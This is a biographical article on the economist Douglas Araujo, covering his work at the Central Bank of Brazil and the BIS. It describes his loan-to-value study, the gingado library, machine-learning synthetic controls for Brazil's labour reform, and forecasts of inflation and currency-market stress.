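# Douglas K. G. Araujo, economist working on machine learning in central banking

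## Career at the Central Bank of Brazil and the BIS

Douglas Kiarelly Godoy de Araujo is an economist in the Research Department of the Central Bank of Brazil. Araujo works on how central banks can use machine learning to forecast inflation and market stress and to estimate the economic effects of policies. Before returning to Brazil in August 2025, Araujo spent nearly seven years at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland.

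Central banks own the BIS. It acts as their bank, hosts meetings of their governors, and employs economists who study money, banks and markets. Its Monetary and Economic Department produces most of its research and statistics. The BIS also houses the secretariat of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and supervisors agree on minimum standards for banks, such as how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. These standards have legal force in a country only once it writes them into its own rules.

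Much of Araujo's early work concerned macroprudential policy, meaning rules that protect the financial system as a whole. These rules address risks that banks share, which a supervisor can miss by checking banks one at a time. For example, each bank may look sound even though all of them have lent against overpriced houses. One common macroprudential rule caps the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the home.

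Machine learning came later in Araujo's career. In a conventional regression, an economist decides beforehand which variables matter and in what form, then estimates a handful of coefficients from the data. In machine learning, an algorithm makes much of that choice by searching the data for patterns that predict the outcome, including thresholds and combinations the economist did not specify. The economist then checks the predictions on data not used to fit the model. This approach appeals to central banks because they have hundreds of daily and monthly series. It also has drawbacks. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for monitoring financial markets*, Aquilina, Araujo and colleagues (2025) note that severe crises are rare, so an algorithm has few examples to learn from, and that many models are "black boxes" whose forecasts a supervisor cannot trace back to a cause.

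### From Brasília to Basel and back

The author note in Araujo and Schmidt's *Artificial intelligence in central banks* gives the fullest account of Araujo's career. Araujo worked in the private sector, in Brazilian financial markets, until 2011, then joined the Central Bank of Brazil and worked on macroprudential supervision until 2015. From 2015 to 2018, Araujo led the development and introduction of Brazil's proportionality framework for prudential regulation.

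The Basel Committee writes its standards for large, internationally active banks. A small local lender that followed them all would spend heavily on calculations and reports while making the financial system hardly any safer. Under a proportionality framework, the regulator sorts institutions by size and risk, then applies the full rules to the big ones and simpler rules to the small ones. It is hard to draw the lines between these groups without making the simpler rules weaker.

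In 2014 Araujo worked on monitoring financial stability as a fellow at the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the BIS that helps supervisors around the world put standards into practice. Between 2015 and 2018 Araujo also joined International Monetary Fund (IMF) missions that helped several countries improve their macroprudential frameworks.

Araujo moved to the BIS in September 2018, first overseeing a range of policy and supervisory topics in the secretariat of the Basel Committee, and switched from regulation to economics in May 2022. The author notes to two earlier articles by Araujo and Bruno, *Machine learning applications in central banking* and *Data science in economy and finance*, give both dates and list Araujo as an economist in the Monetary and Economic Department. The later note in Araujo and Schmidt places the same job, from 2022 to April 2025, at the BIS International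 Data Hub. Both descriptions could be correct, but the notes include no explanation of how the two units relate.

In May 2025 Araujo became "Adviser for data science in economics", according to Araujo and Schmidt, whose note does not name the employer. Araujo returned to the Central Bank of Brazil three months later.

Affiliations on later papers confirm the move. The September 2025 working paper by Aquilina and colleagues lists Araujo under the Central Bank of Brazil, with a footnote stating that Araujo was at the BIS during the work. A month later, in a policy brief on the same research, Aquilina and colleagues describe Araujo as a research economist at the Brazilian bank whose current work deals with the relationship between financial stability and monetary policy, and with machine learning in econometrics. The February 2025 slides for Araujo and Buffett (2025), *sdmx.io*, a contribution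 to a workshop in Rome, list only the BIS. The written paper, which appeared in the 2026 proceedings from the Irving Fisher Committee, a forum of central bank statisticians with its secretariat at the BIS, lists the Central Bank of Brazil.

Several online profiles are out of date and still list the BIS as Araujo's workplace. They include *Douglas Kiarelly Godoy de Araujo* on RePEc, a large index of economics research; *Douglas Araujo* on the site of CEPR, a European network of economists; and the account dkgaraujo on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least some of this is because Araujo's RePEc entry last changed on 7 April 2025, four months before the move, according to EconPapers' *Details about Douglas Kiarelly Godoy de Araujo*, which draws on the RePEc records.

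The Research Department contributes to day-to-day policy as well as academic papers. It is one of four departments responsible for the English edition of the Banco Central do Brasil's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), which the committee that sets interest rates publishes quarterly. The bank's research plan for 2026 to 2029, *Agenda de Pesquisa*, has a heading for big data, artificial intelligence and new analytical tools, which is close to what Araujo had been doing in Basel.

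The published author notes give degrees for several of Araujo's co-authors and none for Araujo.

Douglas Araujo can be confused with Gustavo Silva Araujo, a different person also of the Central Bank of Brazil, who co-wrote a well-cited comparison of machine learning methods for forecasting Brazilian inflation (EconPapers, *Details about Gustavo Silva Araujo*).

### The loan-to-value study

Araujo's most cited research is a study of a Brazilian cap on the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of a mortgage divided by the price of the home. It does not use machine learning. The study dates from Araujo's first period at the Central Bank of Brazil and went through several versions between 2016 and 2020. Araujo wrote it with João Barroso and Rodrigo Gonzalez, who were then both in the Research Department, which Araujo has since joined.

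Brazilian mortgage lending grew from less than 1% of GDP in 2001 to 7% in 2013. In September 2013 the National Monetary Council, which sets the country's financial rules, limited new loans in the main subsidised segment to 90% of the home's price. Loans with a less cautious repayment schedule were limited to 80%, but these were rare. A buyer of a home worth 200,000 reais, close to the average in the study, now had to put down at least 20,000. A larger deposit gives the borrower more to lose by defaulting and leaves the bank better covered if the home's price falls.

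This segment, known by its Portuguese initials SFH, draws its funds from savings accounts and serves mainly the middle class. A second segment, FGTS, lends money from a workers' fund to low- and middle-income households at still lower interest rates. The council's rule did not apply to FGTS, but the body that governs FGTS lending immediately adopted the same 90% limit. Both groups of borrowers therefore faced the same cap at the same time, and Araujo, Barroso and Gonzalez (2017) analysed them separately in *Loan-to-value policy and housing finance*. They point out that Brazil had never used a hard limit of this kind and that the market did not expect it. The surprise matters for the analysis because borrowers who expect a rule may rush to borrow before it takes effect.

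The study links the central bank's credit register, which records practically every mortgage in the country, to the official employment register, which lists workers' wages, age, schooling, sector and time in the job. The combined data cover more than 1.3 million loans over three years around the rule.

The natural method for such a question is a difference in differences, which takes the change over time among people affected by a policy and subtracts the change among unaffected people. Here the affected people are those who would borrow more than 90% if the law allowed it. They are easy to identify before September 2013 because they did borrow more than 90%. After that nobody does, and a borrower whom the cap pushed down to 90% looks the same as one who wanted 90% all along.

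The authors got round this with an estimator by the econometricians Botosaru and Gutierrez. Araujo, Barroso and Gonzalez (2016), in *Loan-To-Value Policy and Housing Loans*, a preliminary draft from May of that year, set out the steps. First they used the loans from before the rule to estimate how likely a borrower with a given wage was to take more than 90%. Call that probability *p*. Next they looked at how the average outcome, say the price of the home, changed at each wage level after the rule. That change must be a mixture of two others:

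change at a given wage = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *a* is the average change among constrained borrowers and *b* the average change among the rest. One wage level gives one equation with two unknowns. Two or more wage levels with different values of *p* are enough to solve for both, and the effect of the cap is *a* minus *b*.

Suppose that before the rule, 10% of borrowers at one wage and 30% at another exceeded the limit. After the rule, the average home gets 2% cheaper in the first group and 8% cheaper in the second. The second group has 20 percentage points more constrained borrowers and a price fall that is 6 points larger, so the fall must be 30 points larger for a constrained borrower than for an unconstrained one (6 divided by 0.2). This calculation doesn't require identifying which borrowers are constrained after the rule.

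The calculation depends on three assumptions that the authors say they cannot fully test. They assume that the two kinds of borrower would have followed parallel trends without the cap, that the link between wages and the wish for a very large loan stayed the same, and that, apart from the cap, the passage of time affected borrowers at all wages alike. The third assumption looks the weakest. If cheap and mid-priced homes followed different price trends in 2014, well-paid and poorly paid buyers would have changed their purchases for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the cap. The authors' main safeguard was to compare only borrowers close to the limit. In the draft's narrowest comparison for SFH, with full controls, this reduces the sample from 1.3 million loans to about 35,000.

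The same resolution also raised the maximum price of a home eligible for an SFH loan from 500,000 reais to as much as 750,000. A sudden inflow of buyers of expensive homes would have made prices harder to compare, so the researchers kept only homes below the old ceiling. Because the resolution also restated the need for careful lending, they confined the main estimates to borrowers with formal jobs, whose income a bank could already verify fairly easily.

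In the 2017 version, constrained SFH borrowers who still bought a home chose one 29% to 35% cheaper and borrowed up to the new limit. They were also less likely to be in arrears twelve months later. In the FGTS segment, Araujo and colleagues found no significant effect on the choice of home or on arrears. They note that average loan-to-value ratios were already lower there and that very high ratios were rare.

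A fall of about a third in the price of the home is large for a cap that lowered the average constrained borrower's loan only from 96.5% to 90% of the price, but the larger deposit helps explain it. With a 96.5% loan, a buyer needs 7,000 reais in cash for a home of 200,000. With a 90% loan, the same cash is enough for a home of only 70,000, and a home a third cheaper than the original, at about 134,000, requires roughly 13,400. The estimate therefore suggests that buyers raised nearly twice as much cash and still bought much cheaper homes.

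The figures on arrears are less secure. The May 2016 draft, which was not meant for quotation and has been replaced by later versions, estimates that in SFH the probability of falling at least 15 days behind in the first year dropped by about 9 percentage points. Only 2% of all SFH borrowers in the draft's sample fell behind. A drop of 9 points is possible only if at least 9% of the constrained group would have fallen behind without the cap, more than four times the general rate. The draft also gives estimates without controls for job and personal characteristics, which include borrowers without formal jobs. These estimates are smaller in the narrower comparisons, and none is statistically significant. The direction of the effect fits earlier research from the United States, Ireland and India cited in the draft, but the exact number is not reliable.

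The findings on FGTS loans changed between versions. In May 2016, Araujo and colleagues reported that constrained SFH borrowers paid 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more interest a year, over terms one and a half to three years shorter, while constrained FGTS borrowers got cheaper and longer loans and fell behind less often. They suggested that banks had read the rule as a warning from the supervisor about SFH in particular. In November 2016, in the first version published by the Central Bank of Brazil, they reported that FGTS loan terms had stayed roughly the same. This removed half of the contrast between the segments on which the warning explanation depended, and the explanation was dropped from the abstract. The 2017 abstract omits interest rates and loan terms and concentrates on homes and arrears.

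The registers contain only loans, so they do not show households that could not raise the deposit and went on renting. The draft acknowledges this, but argues that most constrained borrowers had been so near the limit that a good share of them must have adjusted and bought anyway. That is reasonable, but if the households with the least savings left the market, some of the improvement in arrears would come from the change in who was buying, and the old link between wages and very large loans would no longer describe the remaining buyers. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, whose new loans are safer in either case, but it matters a great deal to a household that wanted a home. The draft also warns against applying the results to countries with caps of 70% or 80%, where the effect could be quite different.

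Nadiejda Watanabe Deane Sá examined the same Brazilian rule with aggregate public data instead of individual loans. Both a difference-in-differences analysis and an analysis of the break in the time series showed statistically significant effects on indicators of credit quality. Unlike the credit register, aggregate data cannot separate constrained borrowers from everyone else.

*Loan-to-value policy and housing finance* came out as a BIS working paper in 2017, as part of a research project involving central banks in the Americas that had their own credit registers. Araujo was still in Brazil at the time and joined the BIS ten months later. Araujo, Barroso and Gonzalez (2020) published the study under the same title in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation*.

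This paper still accounts for most citations of Araujo's work. CitEc's page *Douglas Kiarelly Godoy de Araujo*, updated in February 2026, listed 56 citations, of which 46, or about 82%, were to this paper (37 to the 2017 and 2020 versions and nine to the 2016 version). The paper on gingado, Araujo's open-source machine learning library, had five. Recent citing works include a study of Czech mortgage data and two large reviews of the evidence on macroprudential policy, so the readers are mostly specialists in housing finance and financial regulation. CitEc covers only economics and misses some of Araujo's joint reports, and the machine learning papers date from 2023 or later, so they have had much less time to be cited.

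## Software and a study of Brazil's labour reform

Araujo's work on machine learning began with gingado, a free library of Python code that gives economists ready-made tools for machine learning. Araujo switched from regulation to economics in May 2022 and published the first version of gingado that month, later using it to study whether Brazil's 2017 labour reform made workers more productive.

### gingado

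Machine learning involves a lot of trial and error, because nobody can tell beforehand which algorithm will suit a given problem. In its summary of *gingado* (Araujo, 2023), the BIS adds that testing which extra data series would improve a forecast is slow, and that economists get less encouragement than people in other fields to document their models. *Gingado* offers a tool for each of these problems, plus one that simulates data.

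The extra data come from official sources through SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange), a standard that the BIS, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and others use to publish statistics. Each series has machine-readable labels, such as country, frequency and unit, so one program can fetch and combine series from several institutions. One example in the gingado documentation forecasts the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Brazilian real. The library downloads exchange rates from the European Central Bank, adds central banks' policy interest rates, and gives the model up to ten past values of each series.

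More series also give an algorithm more chances to find a coincidental pattern, so the user needs a standard against which to judge a model. For this purpose, gingado automatically builds a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether interest rates were above 5% last month, and predicts the average outcome of the cases with the same answers. A single tree is erratic because a few unusual cases can change its questions, so the forest averages the predictions of many trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data.

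By default, gingado tries six versions of the forest, with 100 or 250 trees and three limits on the number of variables available at each split. It scores them on data held back from the fitting. For time series, these data always come from later periods, so the model never uses the future to predict the past. The user can then submit other models, and gingado keeps whichever scores best. In a demonstration on artificial data in gingado's *Automatic benchmark model*, a simple linear model became the new benchmark with a score of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.36 for the existing benchmark and 0.34 for an average of all the models.

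gingado also creates a form for documenting each model. It fills in technical details such as the number of trees and the test scores, which according to the gingado documentation should leave the analyst more time to think about ethics. The analyst has to answer the other questions, for example whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect decisions about health or safety, and who might come to harm. gingado does not insist on answers. In the demonstration above, the benchmark works perfectly well while the form still contains only the questions.

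The simulation tool produces panel data, which follow the same people, firms or countries over time. The user sets the size of a made-up policy's effect on some of them, then checks whether a statistical method recovers it. This check isn't possible with real data, because nobody knows the true effect.

gingado is still available, but development seems to have stopped. Version 0.2.7 came out on 26 April 2025, and the last change to the code followed two days later, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, still gave the same date for the last change in December 2025. In late October 2026, the gingado page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still offered version 0.2.7.

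The most likely reason is Araujo's return to Brazil in August 2025. The BIS's *gingado* page lists him as the only core maintainer. A few BIS colleagues contributed tools for loading central bank speeches, monetary policy statements and data on liquidity risk at Tanzanian banks, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gingado*. Aquilina and colleagues planned to release the code for their research on market stress through gingado, but their paper appeared in September 2025, after the last release. The library was never widely used, and in August 2025 Ecosyste.ms counted 113 downloads in a month. Anyone who adopts it now will probably need to make some repairs, since it depends on other Python packages and on data services that keep changing.

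### From synthetic controls to machine controls

To measure the effect of a national policy, an economist has to estimate what would have happened without it. Synthetic control does this with a weighted average of places that did not adopt the policy, known as donors. The economist chooses weights that make the average match the treated place before the policy, then keeps the same weights afterwards. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in a 2003 study of the economic costs of conflict in the Basque Country.

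Suppose a country produces $35,000 per worker just before a reform. Donor A produces $20,000 and donor B $40,000. A mixture of 25% A and 75% B gives $5,000 plus $30,000, which matches the country exactly. Some years later A has reached $22,000 and B $42,000, so the same mixture gives $37,000. If the country itself now produces $38,000, the estimated effect of the reform is $1,000 per worker. In general:

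effect in year *t* = *Y*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)

where *Y* is the actual outcome and *N* the estimated outcome without the policy. Real studies match many years before the policy instead of one, and usually draw on more than two donors.

The economist still decides which countries can be donors and which characteristics to compare, and these decisions can change the result. Readers may also suspect the economist of picking whichever donors gave the desired answer. *Synthetic controls with machine learning* (Araujo, 2024) leaves both decisions to algorithms and uses another algorithm for the weighting. Araujo calls the result "machine controls".

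Araujo chooses the donor countries using affinity propagation, an algorithm that sorts countries into groups. It starts from the similarity between each pair of countries, measured here by the squared difference in their output per worker before the reform. For each pair, it then calculates how well one country would serve as the centre of a group containing the other, compared with rival centres, and how well that centre would suit the remaining countries. It repeats the calculation until the groups stop changing. The other members of Brazil's group become the donors. The economist doesn't set the number or size of the groups, though one setting, which Araujo leaves at its usual value, influences how many form.

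A random forest, trained only on years before the reform, predicts Brazil's output per worker in a given year from the donor countries' output per worker in the same year. Ordinary synthetic control gives each donor one fixed weight, usually between zero and one. In a random forest, a donor's influence can vary with its own output and the other donors' output.

Araujo used the last algorithm, t-SNE, to check how well synthetic Brazil matched the real one. It turns each country's whole series into a point on a flat map and places similar countries close together. If the match is good, synthetic Brazil should be closer to the real Brazil than any other country is. Because the map depends partly on random starting positions, Araujo drew it 100 times, and synthetic Brazil was the closest point every time.

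This check is weaker than it looks because the forest was trained on Brazil's own figures for the years on the map, so it should reproduce them closely. A harder test would leave the last few years before the reform out of the training data and measure how well the forest predicts them. Araujo used held-back years to choose the forest's settings, but the paper does not report the size of the errors. The main attraction of t-SNE is that it can summarise many characteristics without anyone choosing among them, but this mattered little here because the only characteristic was output per worker.

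### The 2017 labour reform

Brazil passed four labour laws in 2017, and the main one took effect that November. It made dismissals cheaper when employer and worker agree on them, let collective agreements override many legal rules, and allowed contracts that pay only for hours worked. It also made union fees voluntary and discouraged workers from suing their employers. Policymakers expected labour to move to where it was most useful, raising productivity by 1.5% to 2.0% a year.

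In *Machine controls*, a worked example with code for gingado users, Araujo measured productivity as output per worker, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. The data are annual estimates for 2000 to 2022 from the International Labour Organization, which produces them partly with statistical models. Araujo treated 2000 to 2016 as the period before the reform.

In the 2024 paper, the algorithm selected 26 donors: Albania, Barbados, Belarus, Belize, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Egypt, Eswatini, Fiji, Guyana, Iraq, Jamaica, Kazakhstan, Mauritius, Namibia, Palestine, Paraguay, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Serbia, Tunisia and Yemen.

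Even a good synthetic control will drift away from the real country by chance, so Araujo ran placebo tests. Each test treats one donor country as if it had passed the reform instead of Brazil, builds a machine control for it, and measures the gap between its actual and predicted output. An effect in Brazil would be credible if Brazil's gap stood out from these placebo gaps, but it lay well within their range in every year after the reform. Araujo concluded that the reform had no discernible effect on productivity.

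In an earlier study that Araujo cites, Serra, Bottega and Sanches (2022) looked at unemployment instead. They used ordinary synthetic control with nearby countries as donors and also found no discernible effect of the reform.

Araujo suggests several explanations. Cheaper labour may keep inefficient firms in business, and workers who can lose their jobs more easily have less reason to learn skills that only their current employer needs. Or the real obstacle may be poor education, which the reform did not touch. Araujo also proposes a test of whether the reform at least made it easier to hire and fire. If it did, employment should follow GDP more closely than before, while signs of how hard people work, such as workplace accidents, should follow it less closely. The test has to wait until there is enough data from outside the pandemic.

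### Unlikely donors and undetected effects

Few economists would choose Albania or Mauritius as a comparison for Brazil. Araujo admits that accepting the list almost requires "a leap of faith", but argues that choosing countries by hand has no natural stopping point. An economist who starts with Brazil's neighbours has to explain why Mexico is missing, then the United States and China as trading partners, then India or Indonesia as large emerging economies. Araujo adds that a donor's output per worker only has to help predict Brazil's, and that the donor need not resemble Brazil in other ways or explain anything that happens there.

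That is a fair defence against the charge of picking donors to get a result, but the exercise still involves judgement. Araujo grouped countries by their level of output per worker because levels reflect deeper features of an economy, but says that adjusting for scale first, so that only the movements counted, was a reasonable alternative. This choice largely explains the odd list, since it groups countries that are about equally productive, whatever their size or industries. The list is also not very stable. Five of the 26 donors are different in the worked example, where Algeria, Botswana, Bulgaria, North Macedonia and South Africa appear in place of Belize, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Jamaica and Paraguay.

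Costa Rica and Paraguay are problematic donors because they had recently reformed their own labour laws, which is why Serra and colleagues left them out. Araujo replies that many countries frequently adjust their labour laws, and that donors with similar reforms would make an effect in Brazil harder to find. That would be reassuring if Araujo had found an effect, but he did not, and if reforms also raised productivity in the donor countries, they would hide the benefit in Brazil.

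The weights are also harder to inspect. Ordinary synthetic control lists them, so a reader can see that a country counts for 25% and object to it, but a forest has no such list. Araujo acknowledges the loss of transparency and publishes one sample tree and a chart of how much each country contributes to the forest. The chart helps, but Araujo warns that a country with a low score can still meaningfully affect the estimate.

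A bigger problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that a random forest cannot predict outcomes outside the range it learned from. Each prediction is an average of past outcomes, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. In the earlier example, the donors' growth lifted the ordinary synthetic control to $37,000. If the country's record before the reform was $35,000, a forest could not predict more than that, so it would estimate the effect at $3,000 or more instead of $1,000.

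Synthetic Brazil could therefore never be more productive than the real Brazil had been at its best before 2017. Once most donors had grown past their earlier levels, the forest probably matched them to the last years before the reform and predicted something close to Brazil's output in those years. If so, the study comes close to simply comparing Brazil before and after the reform.

The same limit distorts the placebo tests. A donor that grew by 2% a year after 2016, with no reform, would be almost 13% above its 2016 level by 2022. If 2016 was its best year so far, the forest could not predict any of that growth, and all of it would appear as a placebo gap. The gains policymakers promised from the reform, counted from 2018, add up to only about 8% to 10% by 2022, so Brazil could have received all of them and still have stayed inside the placebo range. Araujo drew a second chart without Guyana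 and Yemen, whose gaps were extreme, but this does not correct for donors that grew steadily.

Araujo does not say how small an effect the test could have detected. The only years after the reform and before the pandemic are 2018 and 2019, and by the end of 2019 the promised gains would have come to 3% or 4%. A synthetic control based on 17 years of earlier data would have to be very accurate to detect an effect that small. Adding effects of 2%, 5% or 10% to artificial data with gingado's simulation tool and counting how often the method finds them could help answer the question, but the paper does not include this exercise.

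The result still shows that the reform did not set off a productivity boom. In the worked example, Araujo describes Brazil's gap as close to zero throughout the years after the reform. Since the prediction cannot exceed Brazil's earlier peak, output per worker did not rise much above that peak. The study is much weaker evidence on whether productivity would have been lower without the reform, which is a real possibility because Brazil was just coming out of a deep recession.

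In the paper, Araujo presents the three algorithms as modules that researchers can use separately. He suggests simpler linear weights for cases with few years and many donors, and forests for cases with far more years than donors. The Brazilian study has 17 years and 26 donors, so by this advice linear weights were the natural choice. They would also have been easier to inspect and could have followed the donors' growth. Araujo calls the application "admittedly simple" and meant it mainly as an illustration of the method. He also suggests scanning a large set of banks for those whose figures look normal but differ from what a supervisor would expect based on similar banks. Machine controls may be better suited to this use, because a person would then examine each case.

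### Central bank models and sdmx.io

Araujo has also encouraged other institutions to publish their code, and keeps a collection on GitHub of macroeconomic models that central banks and finance ministries have made public. These models are sets of equations for the whole economy, which central banks use to forecast inflation and estimate the effects of interest rate changes. Many banks describe the equations in papers, but outsiders who want to run the models must program them from scratch.

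*Open-sourced central bank macroeconomic models* (Araujo, 2025) assesses 19 models with public code as of September 2023. Twelve came from central banks and seven from finance ministries and similar bodies. Araujo checked each against 18 criteria, such as whether the code is easy to find, whether it runs from start to finish and whether outsiders can suggest changes, and decided doubtful cases in the model's favour.

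Most did well on access and documentation. Only two had automatic tests to catch errors when the code changes, and only one, from the European Central Bank, had guidelines for outside contributors. Eight had no explicit licence, so outsiders had no legal permission to copy and adapt the code. The Central Bank of Brazil, where Araujo had worked and would work again, had recently overhauled its main model, SAMBA, but had not published the code.

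Araujo argues that publishing a model makes policy easier to predict and allows outsiders to find mistakes. Economists such as Blanchard and Summers have already used the Federal Reserve's public model to simulate the US economy. But private forecasters might rely too heavily on an official model and neglect better information of their own, or treat its output as a promise about interest rates. Araujo thinks central banks can manage these risks by explaining that a model is only one input to a decision. Araujo recommends inexpensive steps: putting the code in a public repository, listing it on one web page, writing a tutorial, and replacing paid software with free alternatives, perhaps with AI translating the code.

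The 2026 chapter by Araujo and Buffett returns to SDMX, the data standard behind gingado. They argue that most data scientists in economics have never heard of it or think it is only for the agencies that produce statistics. The sdmx.io project is meant to change this with free software, tutorials and ready-made set-ups that an institution can install quickly. A branch of the project, sdmx4ds, publishes short analyses with all their code, so readers can rerun them or adapt them to other countries. Early examples cover energy prices in the European Union, the total assets of central banks, and the effect of high cocoa prices on productivity in Cameroon. Araujo and Buffett argue plausibly that common labels save analysts time cleaning data, but they do not measure how much.

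## Forecasting inflation and market stress

Araujo has co-written two papers that apply machine learning to forecasting. One uses the wording of central bank statements to forecast inflation. The other uses daily market data to forecast strains in currency trading three months ahead, then uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text, to search the news for possible causes.

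Both papers compare their results with an autoregression, which forecasts a series only from its own past values. This benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds because inflation and market conditions usually change slowly, which makes recent values a good guide, and because more elaborate models often lose accuracy by fitting chance patterns in past data.

### Inflation forecasts from central bank statements

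*Word2Prices* (Araujo, Bokan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the prepared statements that the President of the European Central Bank (ECB) reads out at monetary policy press conferences help to forecast euro area inflation. Each statement explains the interest rate decision, then discusses growth, inflation and the risks to the economy. Of Araujo's co-authors, Nikola Bokan and Michele Lenza work at the ECB, and Fabio Comazzi works at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund. CEPR first published the paper in December 2024, and BIS and ECB versions followed in 2025.

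Economists often turn text into data by measuring its tone, for example by counting words from a list of positive and negative terms. Araujo and colleagues instead used embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words with similar meanings. They produced the embeddings with Word2Vec, a small neural network trained to predict a word in the statements from up to five words on either side. Each word starts with 100 random numbers, which the program adjusts to improve its predictions. "Wages" and "production" tend to appear in similar surroundings, so their numbers end up close together.

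The authors averaged the embeddings of all the words in a statement, then averaged the statements in each quarter. They condensed the resulting 100 quarterly series into four using principal components, which are weighted sums that preserve as much of the common movement as possible. The forecasting model predicts inflation from the last four quarters of inflation and of these four text series.

Even this small model has 21 coefficients in its inflation equation, and the first forecast was based on only about 20 usable quarters of data. The authors therefore used a Bayesian method that keeps each coefficient near zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. As a check, they put all 100 series into a different model, and its forecasts for the next quarter were almost the same.

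Averaging Word2Vec vectors discards word order, so "inflation is rising and growth is falling" gets the same average as "growth is rising and inflation is falling". The method therefore captures a statement's main subjects much better than its claims about them. The authors describe it as a rough way to find the "average" topic.

### How far the errors fell

Araujo and colleagues imitated the position of a forecaster working at the time. They trained Word2Vec on statements from 2002 to the end of 2007 and forecast core inflation, which excludes energy and food, one to four quarters ahead. Then they added a quarter of data, retrained everything and forecast again, continuing through 2023. They judged the forecasts by a ratio:

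relative error = mean squared error with the text ÷ mean squared error of the autoregression

A ratio below 1 means the text helped. The table gives the results for the nearest and furthest horizons. For comparison, the authors used ready-made embeddings from two larger language models, Google's BERT and the OpenAI model. The topic model sorts the vocabulary into themes and measures how much of each statement belongs to each theme. It comes from slides that Lenza presented for Araujo and colleagues at the Bank of Spain in November 2025.

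| Source of the text measure | 2008–23, one quarter ahead | 2008–23, four quarters ahead | 2008–19, one quarter ahead | 2008–19, four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Tone of remarks on inflation | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Topic model (average of several) | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.23 |
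| Number of times "inflation" appears | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.13 |

Word2Vec improved forecasts at every horizon, but over the full period it barely helped with the next quarter. Its best result over that period was a 17% fall in squared error four quarters ahead, which makes the typical error about 9% smaller. The results were better before the pandemic, with a typical error about 17% smaller at the same horizon. Euro area inflation was persistently low then, and the text helped the model capture this.

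The authors conclude that embeddings extract more from the statements than measures of tone do, which is true before the pandemic. Over the full period, however, the tone of remarks on inflation did slightly better than Word2Vec one and two quarters ahead, and Word2Vec was clearly better only at longer horizons. The topic model matched Word2Vec at four quarters over the full period but failed badly before the pandemic, so Word2Vec was the more reliable of the two across both periods. The paper does not report whether any of these differences is statistically significant, which matters because the test covers only 16 years and errors in forecasts for overlapping periods tend to be correlated.

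The ECB's staff prepare their own inflation projections for the policymakers, and the statements draw on them. The text might therefore just repeat what the staff already think. To find out, Araujo and colleagues looked for the mixture of two forecasts that would have been most accurate:

combined forecast = constant + *λ* × text forecast + (1 − *λ*) × staff-based forecast

If the text added nothing, its weight, *λ*, would be close to zero. Before the pandemic, *λ* was between 0.52 and 0.56 for forecasts two to four quarters ahead. Over the full period, only the four-quarter weight, 0.68, was clearly above zero. The authors suggest that the statements also reflect how policymakers judge the risks, which can differ from the staff's view. The staff-based forecast came from a statistical model that used the staff's projections as inputs, so the test does not directly compare the text with the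 staff's published numbers.

BERT and the OpenAI model are also subject to look-ahead bias. A model trained on text from after the forecast date may use information that was not available at the time. Retraining such large models every quarter would have been impractical, so the authors relied on Word2Vec. They note that the larger models had no great advantage before the pandemic, and tentatively suggest that the bias may not always matter.

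Hindsight also probably doesn't explain BERT's success after 2019. The paper cites the 2018 version of BERT, and if the study used that version, the model's training text predated the pandemic and the inflation that followed. BERT takes a word's context into account, which may have helped more when the statements described unfamiliar events. Hindsight is harder to rule out for the newer OpenAI model. *DatedGPT* (2026) addresses this problem with a series of small language models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. Comparisons with these models showed a statistically significant look-ahead bias in financial forecasting.

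Araujo and colleagues do not yet fully understand what their measure captures. According to Lenza's slides, it works best when the statements signal serious downside risks, and the embeddings then lie close to words about such risks. The researchers also lack a good way to calculate the uncertainty around the forecasts, and they have not tested the measure on other central banks' statements, which may be less regular than the ECB's.

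### A warning signal from the euro and the yen

Araujo wrote the second paper with BIS colleagues Matteo Aquilina, Gaston Gelos, Taejin Park and Fernando Pérez-Cruz. They wanted to forecast market dysfunction, when trading becomes so difficult that prices are no longer consistent with each other.

Suppose a euro sells for 160.00 yen directly. It also buys 1.10 dollars, and each dollar buys 145.40 yen, so a euro is worth 159.94 yen through dollars. A trader could sell 10 million euros for yen directly, buy them back through dollars and keep the difference of 0.06 yen per euro, or 600,000 yen before trading costs. This is called triangular arbitrage. It normally pushes the prices back together within seconds, so gaps that persist suggest that something is stopping traders.

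Aquilina and colleagues measured the gap every minute and calculated its standard deviation for each day. A simple average would have been misleading, because a gap of 0.06 yen in the morning and one of −0.06 in the afternoon would cancel out. They then averaged the daily figures over 20 days to remove noise, and tried to forecast this average for a 20-day window starting 60 business days later.

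The model uses 125 daily series, including gaps in other currencies, share prices, bond yields, the cost of trading the main currencies and option prices that show which way investors fear a currency will move. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads these series in date order and carries a memory from one day to the next. The authors chose a type called long short-term memory, which updates its memory like this:

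new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new information

The network calculates *f* and *i*, both between 0 and 1, from each day's data and its previous output. If the old memory is 0.8, the new information is 0.5, *f* is 0.25 and *i* is 0.8, the new memory is (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. On a day of sudden turmoil, a low *f* lets the network drop most of its memory of calmer times.

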